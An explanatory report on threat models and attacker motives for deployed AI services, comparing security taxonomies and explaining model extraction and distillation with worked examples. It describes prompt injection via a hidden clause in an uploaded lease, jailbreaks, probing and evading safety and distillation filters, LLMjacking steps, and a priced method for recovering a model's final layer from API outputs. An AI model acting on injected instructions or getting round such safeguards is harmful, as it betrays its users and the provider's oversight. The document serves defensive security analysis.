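# Threat models and attacker motives for deployed frontier AI services

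## What is a deployed AI service, and what is there to attack?

A deployed frontier AI service is a leading AI model that a company offers to the public or to businesses through an app, a programming interface (API) that other software can call, or a cloud platform such as Amazon Web Services. Examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. The company that runs the model and sells its use is the provider. In July 2026, *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) counted all of the most capable models as closed. Customers of a closed model send requests to machines the provider controls and never see the inside of the model.

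The core of a deployed AI service consists mainly of weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model without the provider. The rest of the service is a fairly ordinary online business with customers, invoices, servers and a brand, and it faces many of the same risks as any other online business. Some attackers want to copy the model or learn the company's secrets. Others want to hurt the provider or its users, or to use the product without paying. A provider with a limited security budget has to decide how much each of these threats matters, so it needs to know what it has that attackers might want.

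### One request, step by step

Suppose an employee of a small property company uploads a lease to a contract-checking app and asks it to compare the lease with last year's and write an email to a colleague listing the differences. A software firm built the app, and a provider runs the model behind it.

The app sends the request along with an API key, a secret string that identifies the software firm as a paying customer. Anthropic's *API Key Best Practices* likens the key to a credit card number, since anyone who obtains it can run up charges on the owner's account. Keys often leak through ordinary mistakes, such as a developer publishing code with the key still in it. If the firm has built the key into the app, an attacker can take the app apart and extract the key. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of attacks on real systems, includes this threat.

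If the account behind the key has passed the provider's identity checks, it is worth more than its credit balance to someone who could not pass them. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires some users to present an original government ID, and they may also have to take a live selfie. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* limits each person to one verified account or organisation and accepts ID only from countries that OpenAI supports.

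The next part of the service is its filters. These are mostly classifiers, which Anthropic describes as smaller automated AI systems that detect risky requests or harmful output. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks on its Fable 5 and 5.1 models cover everything the model reads, so a sentence in the lease could trigger a block even though the employee never typed it. Some checks protect other people by blocking help with hacking or dangerous biology. Others protect the provider by looking for distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs, and for attempts to extract the model's summarised reasoning.

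Attackers can also target the filters, since a person who learns what triggers them can work around them. If blocked requests are free, an attacker can test the filters without paying. In June 2026, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) told developers in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that they would not be charged for a request blocked before any output. By September, Anthropic was charging for such refusals in three categories (biology, distillation and the development of frontier models), and said it did so to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

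If the request passes, it reaches the model. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) distinguishes two machines at this stage. An API server turns the prompt into tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and handles most of the surrounding logic. An inference server then runs the model on specialised chips to produce the answer. Both need the user's text unencrypted, but only the inference server needs the weights. The inference server therefore holds the customer's secrets, the provider's most expensive asset, the weights (Rescorla puts the cost of initial training at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars), and scarce computing power. Brauchler's *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (2024) lists that computing power as a possible target in its own right.

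The provider's trade secrets also include the software that serves the model, the model's internal design and the methods used to train it. The system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words, is a weaker secret. Rescorla notes that researchers have repeatedly prompted models to reveal theirs, and that the security project OWASP advises against treating the system prompt as a secret at all.

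The machines that run a model may not belong to the company that trained it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) distinguishes the model's owner, the user who owns the data, and the service provider, often a cloud company, whose computers run the model. Each would like to keep its secrets without trusting the other two, which takes special hardware. Without that hardware, according to Cohere's *Security Model*, the infrastructure provider can read anything in the host machine's memory.

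The model in the example cannot find last year's lease or send an email by itself, so it produces specially structured text that names a tool. As Rescorla explains, the software around the model (the agent wrapper) detects this text, runs the tool and feeds the result back to the model, repeating the cycle until the model has what it needs. The user may see none of this. The list of assets now also covers everything the tools can reach, including the mailbox, the shared drive and perhaps a payment card. An attacker can target these through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the model reads, such as a clause in white text at the foot of the lease, so that the model acts for the attacker instead of its user.

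The service then returns an answer to the customer, who has paid for it and will rely on it, so an attacker who can alter the answer can do damage. A competitor may instead want answers in bulk as training material, and has no need to alter them.

Providers keep copies of this data. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, and keeps conversations stored through its API until the customer deletes them. Temporary files sit in rented workspaces called containers, and cached data can remain on the machines with the AI chips for up to 24 hours. Since June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required 30 days of retention for its most capable models, even for businesses that had previously arranged for Anthropic to keep nothing. Anthropic keeps this data to detect attacks that show up only across many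 requests, as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations on a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. But the policy also creates a store of confidential conversations that someone could steal, so Anthropic protects it with access controls and tamper-proof logs. The storage space itself can also be useful, because Anthropic holds files uploaded through its Files API until the customer removes them.

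Finally, the provider calculates the bill. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Two 7,500-word leases come to about 20,000 tokens, so processing them once and generating a 1,000-token answer costs about 20 cents. A thief who used the same key to generate 100 million output tokens would leave the software firm with a $4,000 bill.

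Availability and reputation are assets of the whole service rather than of any single step. Availability means that the service works when customers need it. Reputation can suffer even when nobody has tampered with the provider's systems. *Attacking LLMs and AI Agents* (2025) considers attackers who insert advertisements or malicious content into answers on their way to the user, and points out that users will at first blame the model rather than suspect the platform between them and the model.

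### One stolen key, several motives

In security, an asset is anything that has value to an organisation, according to ASPR's *Appendix B*, a US government glossary. A threat model describes who might attack a system, why, by what means, and what they are after. Defenders use it to decide where to defend. NIST's *threat modeling*, an entry in the US standards agency's glossary, describes the exercise as a form of risk assessment that covers both the attack and the defence.

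An attacker's motive is why they attack. Their technical goal is what they need a computer to do, such as reveal a file or accept a request, and their method is how they get it to do so. The three are easy to confuse because motives, unlike technical goals and methods, mostly leave no traces in logs.

An attacker might find the software firm's API key in a public code repository. The method is searching published code, and the technical goal is to send requests on the firm's account. The attacker could be a student who cannot afford a subscription, a dealer who plans to resell the access, a rival AI developer using the firm's identity to collect answers for training its own model, or a former employee who wants the app to fail. OpenAI warns that a compromised key can lead to data loss, unexpected charges, a used-up monthly quota and interrupted access. Any of these could be the goal or only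 a side effect, depending on the attacker.

The attacker's motive changes which defences work. A hard spending limit caps what the student or the dealer can take. It does much less against a rival with a thousand keys who stays under the limit on each. It can even help the former employee, because once the limit is reached, the provider may also block the firm's own requests, a drawback that OpenAI acknowledges.

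Motive also affects how likely an attack is. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit or trigger by accident, and risk as a combination of likelihood, exposure and impact. A serious weakness that nobody has a reason to exploit may therefore carry less risk than a modest one that thousands of people would profit from exploiting.

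### Three families of motive

The motives for attacking an AI service fall roughly into three groups. An attacker may want to gain an advantage by obtaining a copy of the model, the methods behind it, or confidential information about its users. An attacker may also want to harm the provider or the people who depend on the service, or to take computing power, storage or paid access. Published taxonomies use different categories, and many sort attacks by technique and leave out motive.

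The list omits profit because it can motivate any of the three. A criminal can sell stolen secrets, accept payment for knocking a service offline, or resell access. In a draft vocabulary of attacker types, the standards body OASIS describes crime syndicates as almost entirely driven by gain, even when they work for clients with political or nationalistic aims. An attack they carry out for such a client therefore has two motives, the client's and their own, and the client's is probably the better guide to the likely target.

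A single attack can also belong to more than one family. A developer who trains a model on answers bought with stolen keys takes resources to gain an advantage, and also harms the owner of the keys, though that harm was never the goal. Extortion is even harder to classify, because the attacker threatens harm but would rather have the money. It helps to classify attacks by what the attacker wants, because nearly all of them would count as harm if they were classified by what the victim loses.

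### Who the attackers are

- States look for military, economic or intelligence advantage, and they can afford to be patient. The think tank RAND has defined five levels of security for model weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that the top two are meant to withstand attackers ranging from leading cyber-capable institutions to the most capable nation-states.
- Rival companies want a model's abilities or the know-how behind it. OASIS counts vendors and partners as potential competitors too, and some of those have legitimate access to begin with.
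- Criminals want money, and will go after whichever asset is easiest to turn into it: an account to resell, data to hold to ransom, a server to rent out.
- Political attackers want to punish, embarrass or obstruct a company or a government. For them publicity can matter more than the damage itself.
- Insiders already have access, whether as staff of the provider or of the cloud company that hosts it. *LLM in the Middle* includes changes to the model or its settings among the things they could do, as well as reading sensitive data. Insiders can have any of the motives above, or simply a grudge.
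- Ordinary people want to use the product and run into its price or a regional ban. *Attacking LLMs and AI Agents* describes users who cannot afford the fees turning to free or cheap resellers, some of which offer unlimited use for $10. These customers may be paying for stolen access without knowing it, and they are handing their conversations to a stranger.

### Attack and misuse

Attacking a service differs from misusing it in whose assets are at stake. A fraudster who pays for an account and gets the model to write a phishing email is misusing the service, and the victim is whoever opens the email. If the same fraudster broke into the provider's storage to read other customers' conversations, that would be an attack on the service. The technique used doesn't reliably distinguish the two, because jailbreaking (getting a model to break its own safety rules) can be a step towards either.

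Harm to third parties matters here only where it creates demand for stolen or anonymous access. Someone planning a crime has reason to avoid identity checks, and the most capable models are also the hardest to get. Before Fable 5, Anthropic had released models of that class only to a small number of vetted partners. Identity checks therefore affect both misuse and attacks on the service. In 2025 Outlook Business' *OpenAI to Require ID Verification for Businesses to Access Future AI Models* reported that OpenAI's planned check was meant both to curb unsafe use and to deter theft of intellectual property, after an investigation into data extraction by a group linked to the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Such checks also raise the value of any account that has already passed them. A dealer has little reason to check whether the buyer of such an account is a malware author or a student in an unsupported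 country.

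## How do security taxonomies sort attacks and motives?

Security engineers usually sort attacks by the property of a system that the attack damages. The classical triad of properties is confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only the right people can read something, and integrity means that data and programs stay as their owner intended. In the lease example, a thief who reads the lease breaks its confidentiality, someone who alters the model's list of differences breaks the list's integrity, and someone who knocks the app offline breaks its availability.

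Stolen use fits poorly into the triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability. A person who runs a chatbot on another firm's API key may read no secrets, change no data and leave the service running, but the firm is billed for the use. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains several catalogues of attack methods. One of them, ATT&CK, covers attacks on computer systems in general and has an entry on hijacked cloud services that includes LLMjacking. LLMjacking means using stolen keys, accounts or exposed servers to run language models at someone else's expense. MITRE ATT&CK's *Resource Hijacking* (2024) lists the type of impact as availability, and mentions used-up quotas as well as costs. This is a fair description of what can go wrong for the victim, but a poor guide to the motive of the thief, who wants the service to keep running.

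### NIST's four objectives

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, adapt the triad to AI. Their taxonomy, which NIST published in March 2025 as AI 100-2e2025, treats predictive AI (a spam filter, say) separately from generative AI. It sorts attacks by the stage of the model's life at which they happen, and by the attacker's objective, capabilities and knowledge. Generative AI has four objectives:

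- Availability breakdown: stopping other people from getting timely access to the model or its output.
- Integrity violation: making the system produce what the attacker wants instead of what it is for.
- Privacy compromise: getting at restricted information, such as the weights or the documents the model can read. Ordinary security taxonomies would call this a breach of confidentiality.
- Misuse enablement: getting round technical limits that the owner has put on the system's use.

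The triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability has no obvious place for misuse. A jailbreak could count as an integrity violation, since the model stops doing what its owner intended, but the attacker is the user, who gets exactly the answer they asked for. Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy has a separate category for misuse, which the previous edition already included for generative AI, according to Cisco. They do not divide this category by what the person is trying to produce, because the same tricks often work whatever the restriction protects, so someone seeking instructions for a nerve agent is in the same category as someone seeking a rude limerick.

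Vassilev and colleagues define an attacker's objective by the system property the attacker wants to violate, so an objective in this taxonomy is a technical goal and not a motive. Their index lists prompt injection under all four objectives. Attacks that force a model to do extra computation count as availability attacks, whether the attacker wants to cause an outage or run up a large bill. Model extraction, which means learning a model's parameters or reproducing its behaviour by querying it, comes under privacy. Vassilev and colleagues note that extraction is often only a step towards other attacks, since someone who knows the weights can design stronger ones. Many security researchers use extraction this way, but a rival developer may want only the copy.

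The other headings cover the attacker's means. Capability here is a kind of access, such as the ability to send queries or alter training data, and has little to do with the budget and skill that RAND's security levels measure. Knowledge ranges from black-box attacks, where the attacker sees only what any customer sees, to white-box attacks, where the attacker knows everything about the system. According to the taxonomy, white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, and researchers study them to test the worst case. This is one reason academic threat models can differ from real incidents.

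The taxonomy also covers only attacks that exploit how machine learning works. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the surrounding platform to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies, so their taxonomy has no entry for stolen API keys. That scope is sensible for a document about machine learning, but a provider who used this taxonomy alone would miss many of the ways to attack an online business.

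### ATLAS and the steps of an attack

MITRE ATLAS, a counterpart to ATT&CK for AI systems, breaks an attack into steps. A tactic is the attacker's goal at a given step, such as reconnaissance, initial access, exfiltration (getting data out) or impact. A technique is a way of achieving that goal. Its case studies describe whole attacks as sequences of techniques.

ATLAS grew quickly from 15 tactics and 66 techniques in September 2025 (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025) to 16 tactics and 101 techniques in version 2026.05 the following May (MITRE, 2026). *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that ATLAS switched to monthly releases and expanded its material on language models and agents. ATT&CK also added AI-focused techniques in version 20, released in October 2026 (MITRE ATT&CK, *Updates*, 2026).

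Since September 2025, ATLAS has also graded the evidence behind each technique. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research. "Demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise, where friendly testers play the attacker, or in a demonstration on a realistic system. "Realized" means a real attacker has used it in an incident. These grades are valuable for a threat model, though they only show whether something has ever happened, not how often.

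The case study on LLMjacking is a good example of what happens to motive in this format. PromptRiskDB's *LLM Jacking* reproduces it step by step:

1. Unknown attackers use stolen credentials to get into cloud accounts that host language models (privilege escalation).
2. They obtain a tool that tests keys in bulk (resource development).
3. They find out which models the accounts can run and whether anyone is logging the prompts (discovery).
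4. They set up a reverse proxy, a server that passes other people's requests on to the hijacked models (resource development again).
5. The victim faces a bill that could reach thousands of dollars a day (impact).

The likely motive in the LLMjacking case is selling access to other criminals, but this appears only in a remark about what the proxy could be for. The step labeled "impact" mostly describes the victim's loss. A user could find every LLMjacking case in the database by filtering by tactic and still not know which attackers sold access.

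Cost harvesting is an exception, because its definition depends on motive. *Cost Harvesting*, a page in MITRE's D3FEND catalogue of defences that contains the ATLAS text, defines it as deliberately driving a victim's AI service beyond normal capacity to make it cost more. An attacker can send many simple queries or a few very demanding ones, or can plant a prompt that makes an agent do expensive work. MITRE distinguishes this by purpose from resource hijacking, in which the attacker wants to use the computing power rather than raise the victim's costs.

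That distinction would be hard to draw from logs, because ten thousand long requests on a stolen key look much the same whether the sender reads the answers or throws them away. Gibberish prompts would be some evidence that the sender doesn't want the answers, and a ransom note would be stronger evidence. ATLAS states the motive for cost harvesting unusually clearly, but PromptRiskDB shows the technique graded "feasible", so ATLAS had not, at that point, tied it to a real incident.

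### OWASP's lists and Cisco's merger

OWASP keeps two top-ten lists of risks for people who build applications, one for language models and generative AI and another for agents. In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) give examples from both: prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure from the language-model list, and goal hijacking, tool misuse and memory poisoning from the agent list. Most of these are weaknesses that a developer can test for and fix, and they are defined with little reference to the attacker.

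The 2025 edition of OWASP's language-model list includes unbounded consumption, in which an application lets people run far more queries than its owner intended. OWASP counts denial of service, financial loss and model theft among the possible results, so a missing limit can help attackers whether they want to break the service, get free answers or copy the model. Grouping these attacks makes sense for a developer, since a cap on use helps to some degree against each of them, but it is less helpful for a threat model because the cap will not stop all three equally well.

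Chang and colleagues at Cisco, the network equipment company, argue that each existing framework covers only part of the field. In December 2025 they released their own, which has 19 objectives, 40 techniques, 112 subtechniques and 25 categories of harmful content. Cisco keeps an updated version on its website. The researchers also compare their framework with ATLAS, NIST, OWASP and industry guidelines on seven dimensions, none of which is motive. Cisco's framework gets a plain "yes" on all seven, which is unsurprising because Cisco's own researchers did the grading.

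In its definitions, Cisco's framework goes further on motive than the others, because Chang and colleagues define objectives as "the ultimate goals or motives driving adversarial activity". But the listed objectives include jailbreaks, impersonation, and persistence, which means keeping access once inside, and attackers rarely seek persistence for its own sake. Surveillance and model theft come closer to motives. The framework also has a single technique called "cost harvesting / repurposing", filed under availability abuse, which appears to combine the two things that MITRE separates by purpose.

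The numbering assigns each technique to one objective, although Chang and colleagues say that many techniques serve several. The codes are also inconsistent, since the main text uses OB-002 for data theft and the appendix uses it for jailbreaks.

### Recording the motive

VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing, is the scheme behind Verizon's annual data breach reports. After an incident, an analyst fills in a set of fields. The main ones are the actor (who caused it), the action (what they did), the asset (what they did it to) and the attribute (whether it affected confidentiality, integrity or availability). Verizon lists seven kinds of action: malware, hacking, social, misuse, physical, error and environmental. VERIS's *Topic Specific Guidance* gives the example of an employee who loses a laptop. The actor is internal, the action is an error, the asset is the laptop,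 and the attributes are confidentiality and availability. The motive is "N/A" because the loss was unintentional.

For deliberate attacks, VERIS's *Actor Variables* offers these motives:

- financial or personal gain
- espionage or competitive advantage
- ideology or protest
- grudge or personal offence
- fun, curiosity or pride
- fear or duress
- convenience
- aid in a different attack

An analyst can also choose "other" or "unknown", and can select more than one option. VERIS records motive for each actor rather than for the incident, so an employee who acts under threat and the spy who threatens them can have different motives. This list dates from version 1.3 in 2014, and the VERIS schema has since reached at least version 1.3.6.

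VERIS's motive categories fit AI services only roughly. A state spying on a provider falls in the same category as a start-up copying the provider's model. A dealer in stolen keys is also grouped with a student who cannot afford a subscription, because VERIS has no category for people who just want to use the service.

Even rough categories let analysts count how often each motive appears. A Verizon presentation on BrightTALK attributes 67 to 86 percent of the breaches in each annual report from 2014 to 2020 to financial motives, and 10 to 26 percent to espionage. These figures cover breaches of every kind of organisation, so they do not show how often AI services face each motive. They can still correct assumptions about attackers, such as the idea that states only want secrets. In Verizon's 2025 data, according to ASIS International, state-sponsored actors had espionage as a motive in 74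 percent of incidents, money in 28 percent and aid to another attack in 26 percent. The shares exceed 100 percent because some attacks had more than one motive. The dataset is also large, with more than 31,000 incidents in Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), over 22,000 of them confirmed breaches.

### One stolen key under six schemes

Suppose that the person who finds the software firm's leaked key works for a rival AI developer. The rival sends two million questions through the key and trains its own model on the answers. An analyst might classify the incident like this:

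| Scheme | Where the incident goes | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Classical triad | Confidentiality of the key, and arguably of the model; availability if the quota runs out | The bill, the attacker and the motive |
| NIST | Privacy compromise, by model extraction | The stolen key and the motive |
| MITRE ATLAS | Valid accounts; model extraction; intellectual property theft | Who did it, and any separate entry for why |
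| OWASP, language models | Unbounded consumption, if the firm had set no limit | The attacker and the motive |
| Cisco | Credential theft (14.1.1); API query stealing (10.1.1) | Which of the two was the aim, and the motive |
| VERIS | External actor, competitor; hacking; confidentiality; espionage or competitive advantage | How the answers became a second model |

Some of these choices are debatable. If the rival disguised its questions to get past the provider's distillation filter, NIST's misuse category might also apply, because the filter is a technical restriction on use. The triad entry depends on whether a model's behaviour counts as a secret when the provider sells access to it by the token.

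If the attacker were instead a graduate student sending the same questions through the same key to see whether the copying works, the NIST, OWASP and Cisco rows would stay the same, as would the triad. The attack would probably still count as theft of intellectual property in ATLAS. In VERIS, the actor would become an unaffiliated person and the motive would become curiosity, or perhaps personal gain if the student used the work for a thesis. Defenders would want to know which attacker they face, because the student will probably stop after one paper, while the rival will return to copy the next model.

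VERIS has this advantage only if somebody has identified the attacker. When the firm discovers the problem, it has a large bill and the provider has a log of questions from one API key, so an analyst would have to enter "unknown" for both actor and motive. At that stage, the list of techniques in ATLAS is more useful than the VERIS record because it points to the key that needs cancelling.

### Is motive really missing?

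The NIST, ATLAS and OWASP schemes do not have analysts record motive separately, and what Cisco's scheme treats as motive is largely technical goals under another name. The ATLAS entries do, however, often mention motive in their running text. MITRE D3FEND's *Extract AI Model* suggests that an adversary may copy a model to avoid paying for each query. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Intellectual Property Theft* describes adversaries who steal intellectual property and cause the victim economic harm, and adds that a stolen model gives unlimited use without payment, so a few lines cover advantage, harm and free use. MITRE D3FEND's *External Harms* sorts damage by whether it falls on the organisation, its users or the public, which identifies the victims but not the attacker's reasons.

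When a taxonomy describes motive only in prose, nobody can count motives or filter by them. The stated motive can also be a poor guess. A heavy user might plausibly copy a small model to avoid paying per query, but a developer who builds a competing product wants much more than to save on queries.

A taxonomy can reasonably leave out motive because defenders often cannot see it. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research group, finds considerable overlap between the tools and methods of state and corporate espionage. The two differ in their targets, scale and beneficiaries, which a single victim may struggle to judge. Techniques are easier to see. For hijacked cloud services, MITRE ATT&CK's guidance is to look for someone who enables a service or changes its usage policies and then starts heavy work, often from an unauthorised region or under an odd identity. An engineer can act on that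 alert without knowing who is behind the activity.

The argument for recording motive is that it helps defenders first decide what to protect. Intel (2015) argued that motive narrows the list of likely targets because people who want notoriety, for example, ignore assets that would bring them no attention. Motive also affects how long an attacker will keep trying. On this view, a provider worried about dealers should watch its keys, and one worried about spies should be prepared to watch its weights for a long time.

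The two arguments are compatible, since a detection rule has to work on what the defender can see and a threat model has to cover attackers who have not yet appeared. An organisation can also use both kinds of scheme together. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a MITRE research centre, publishes a translation between VERIS and ATT&CK, though it warns that some VERIS fields do not map cleanly. Its *T1496.004 Cloud Service Hijacking Mappings* links the VERIS action "hijack", which means taking control of something and stealing its functionality, to the ATT&CK entry that covers LLMjacking. An analyst could take the technique from ATT&CK and the motive from VERIS, recording the motive as "unknown" until there is evidence.

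However, the "unknowns" will not be spread evenly across motives. According to the same Verizon presentation, a financial attack eventually becomes apparent because money goes missing, whereas espionage can be hard to recognise even after someone has found the intrusion. A stolen key that produces a $4,000 bill will probably be recorded with a motive, but a rival who pays for its own accounts and quietly collects answers may not be recorded at all.

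## How can a model be copied through its answers?

Each answer from a closed model reveals some information about the model. Someone who collects enough answers can work out a few of the weights, build a substitute for one task, or improve their own model overall. The rival developer who sent two million questions through the software firm's key wanted a better model, but other people have other reasons.

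*I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) surveys more than 100 papers on model stealing and defences against it. The motives it lists also appear in the taxonomies: exact weights help an attacker prepare further attacks, and a substitute for one task saves money. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) adds that a copy can help an attacker recover the original's training data. A substitute only has to be right about as often as the original, while a copy for planning attacks should also make the same mistakes.

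Among those who might copy a model's general capability, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) mentions academics who want a strong model for research, companies that want to launch a competing service, and malicious users who want to speed up their projects. Both groups of researchers reason from what a copy would be useful for, so their lists provide little evidence of who actually copies models.

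### Solving for the weights

An attacker can sometimes copy a simple model using school algebra. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) attacked prediction models on BigML's and Amazon's services, exploiting features such as the confidence score that came with each prediction.

Suppose a lender's model takes two facts about an applicant, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant, and converts the total into a probability of approval. An attacker who sees the probability *p* can convert it back into the total, which is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). An applicant with the values (0, 0) gets a total of −1, so the constant is −1. An applicant with (1, 0) gets 1, so the first weight is 2, and one with (0, 1) gets 2, so the second weight is 3. After three queries, the attacker has the whole model. According to Oliynyk and colleagues, attacks of this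 type need one to four queries per parameter.

This doesn't work on a whole language model, which has billions of weights in many layers with nonlinear steps between them. The last layer is an exception, because it is an ordinary matrix multiplication. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this to extract exact information from commercial models for the first time. They write the last step as

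$$z = W \, g(p)$$

where *p* is the prompt and *g*(*p*) is the hidden vector, a list of *h* numbers that the rest of the model computes from the prompt. *W* is a matrix with one row for each of the *l* tokens in the model's vocabulary, and *z* is the resulting list of *l* scores, which the model converts into probabilities for the next token. The number *h*, the hidden dimension, is much smaller than *l*. In the open LLaMA models, for example, *l* is 32,000 and *h* is between 4,096 and 8,192.

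In a toy model with four tokens and a hidden dimension of two, the matrix might produce these four scores: the first hidden number, the second, their sum, and twice the first minus the second.

| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | Scores (visible) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) |
| B | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5) |
| C | (2, −1) | (2, −1, 1, 5) |

The scores for C are exactly the scores for B minus the scores for A. The scores for any further prompt would also be a combination of the scores for A and B, because two hidden numbers can produce only two independent lists. An attacker who sees only the right-hand column can therefore conclude that the hidden dimension is two.

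If the attacker puts *n* lists of scores side by side in a matrix *Q*, then *Q* = *WH*, where the columns of *H* are the hidden vectors. The rank of *Q*, meaning the number of independent lists in it, rises with each new query until it reaches *h*, and cannot go higher.

Real scores contain rounding errors, so the attacker looks for the point where the size of each additional independent direction suddenly drops to almost nothing. Carlini and colleagues found this drop at 2,047 on the open model Pythia-1.4B, which has a hidden dimension of 2,048. On GPT-2 Small they found it at 757, because the model effectively uses only 757 of its 768 dimensions.

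An attacker can also recover *W* itself from the same data, up to an unknown *h* × *h* matrix *G*. Multiplying *W* by *G* and the hidden vector by the inverse of *G* leaves every score unchanged, so the attacker cannot tell from the scores which version the provider has.

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned the full list of scores. But OpenAI and Google gave customers probabilities for the top few tokens and let them adjust the scores of chosen tokens, and the researchers could combine these two features to reconstruct the full list. OpenAI let them try this on five models and confirmed that all the sizes they found were correct.

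| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

After Carlini and colleagues disclosed the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to prevent it or make it more expensive. Each possible fix limits what customers can do. For instance, some developers adjust token scores to force output into a fixed format, which they couldn't do if the provider removed that feature. A milder option is to allow customers to adjust scores or see token probabilities, but not both in the same request, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai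 et al., 2026) reports that many providers have since restricted access to token probabilities.

The attack yields only one layer. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, that layer holds 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or about 2 percent of the total. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the attack beyond this layer and no immediate practical use for the stolen weights. As far as anyone has shown, a thief who wants all the weights of a frontier model would have to break in and take the file, but a rival who only wants a better model has an easier option.

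### Training one model on another's answers

Distillation requires only the original's answers, not its weights. The model that gives the answers is called the teacher, and the one that trains on them is the student. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, give the usual objective, which the training process makes as small as possible:

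$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{t=1}^{|r_i|} \log P_S\left(r_i^{(t)} \mid q_i, r_i^{(<t)}\right)$$

Here *q*ᵢ is the *i*-th of *n* questions, *r*ᵢ is the teacher's response to it, and *t* is a token's position in that response. *P*ₛ is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the question and the earlier tokens in the response. The loss is low when the student would probably have written the same response.

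If the copier can also see the teacher's probabilities *P*ₜ for every possible next token *v*, the objective becomes

$$L_{\text{full}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{t=1}^{|r_i|} \sum_{v} P_T\left(v \mid q_i, r_i^{(<t)}\right) \log P_S\left(v \mid q_i, r_i^{(<t)}\right)$$

Suppose the text so far is "The tenant shall pay the". The teacher gives "rent" a probability of 0.90, "deposit" 0.09 and "piano" 0.01, and then writes "rent". One student has the same probabilities, and another swaps the probabilities of "deposit" and "piano". Both students have a loss of 0.11 when it is measured only on the word the teacher wrote. With the teacher's full probabilities, the first student's loss is 0.36 and the second's is 0.53, so training can correct the second student.

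Libon and colleagues make the same point more generally, that the teacher's full probabilities show which alternatives are similar, and a single label discards that information. A copier with only the text could recover it by asking the same question many times and counting how often "deposit" appears. Hiding the probabilities therefore makes copying slower and more expensive, but not impossible.

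Reasoning traces also help because they give the student more to learn from than the answer alone. Suppose the problem is to find how far Jack drives in nine years if he drives 37,000 miles every four months. The bare answer, 999,000, gives the student only a handful of tokens and doesn't show how to derive them. A trace also shows that a year contains three periods of four months, that Jack therefore drives 111,000 miles a year, and that nine years make 999,000. Each step is small enough for a weak model to learn and reuse in other problems.

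Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov measured the difference in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026), using DeepSeek's R1, an open model whose reasoning anyone can read. Its reasoning traces averaged about 6,100 tokens. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on R1's responses to 10,000 questions, then tested it on competition mathematics (MATH500) and on harder problems in physics, chemistry and mathematics (JEEBench).

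| What the student trained on | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 71.2% | 28.3% |
| R1's answers | 61.0% | 21.6% |
| R1's answers and summaries | 63.0% | 24.0% |
| R1's full traces | 72.2% | 43.7% |

Training this student on the answers alone made it worse. Training it on the full traces added 15 points on JEEBench but barely helped on MATH500, which Zhang and colleagues think Qwen's developers had already optimised the model for.

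### How much does the student gain?

In 2023, many people in the technology industry thought distillation would soon erase the lead of closed models. Gudibande and colleagues tested this idea by training existing models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT, using up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Their broad dataset came from conversations and answers that other people had already published, so they could build it without querying OpenAI.

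The imitations picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style without its accuracy. About 70 crowd workers compared them with ChatGPT on 255 prompts and rated roughly 70 percent of the best imitation's outputs as equal or better, but raters who were not experts could easily miss the errors. On standard tests of knowledge, coding and factual questions, the imitations did no better than the models they had started from, and more imitation data didn't help. Starting from a larger base model helped much more than adding imitation data.

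Copying a narrow skill worked far better. With about 6,000 synthetic examples of one type of factual question, the student quickly approached ChatGPT's accuracy on that type. So even in 2023, a company could probably have used this method to avoid paying for one repetitive task, but it could not have built a general rival to ChatGPT this way.

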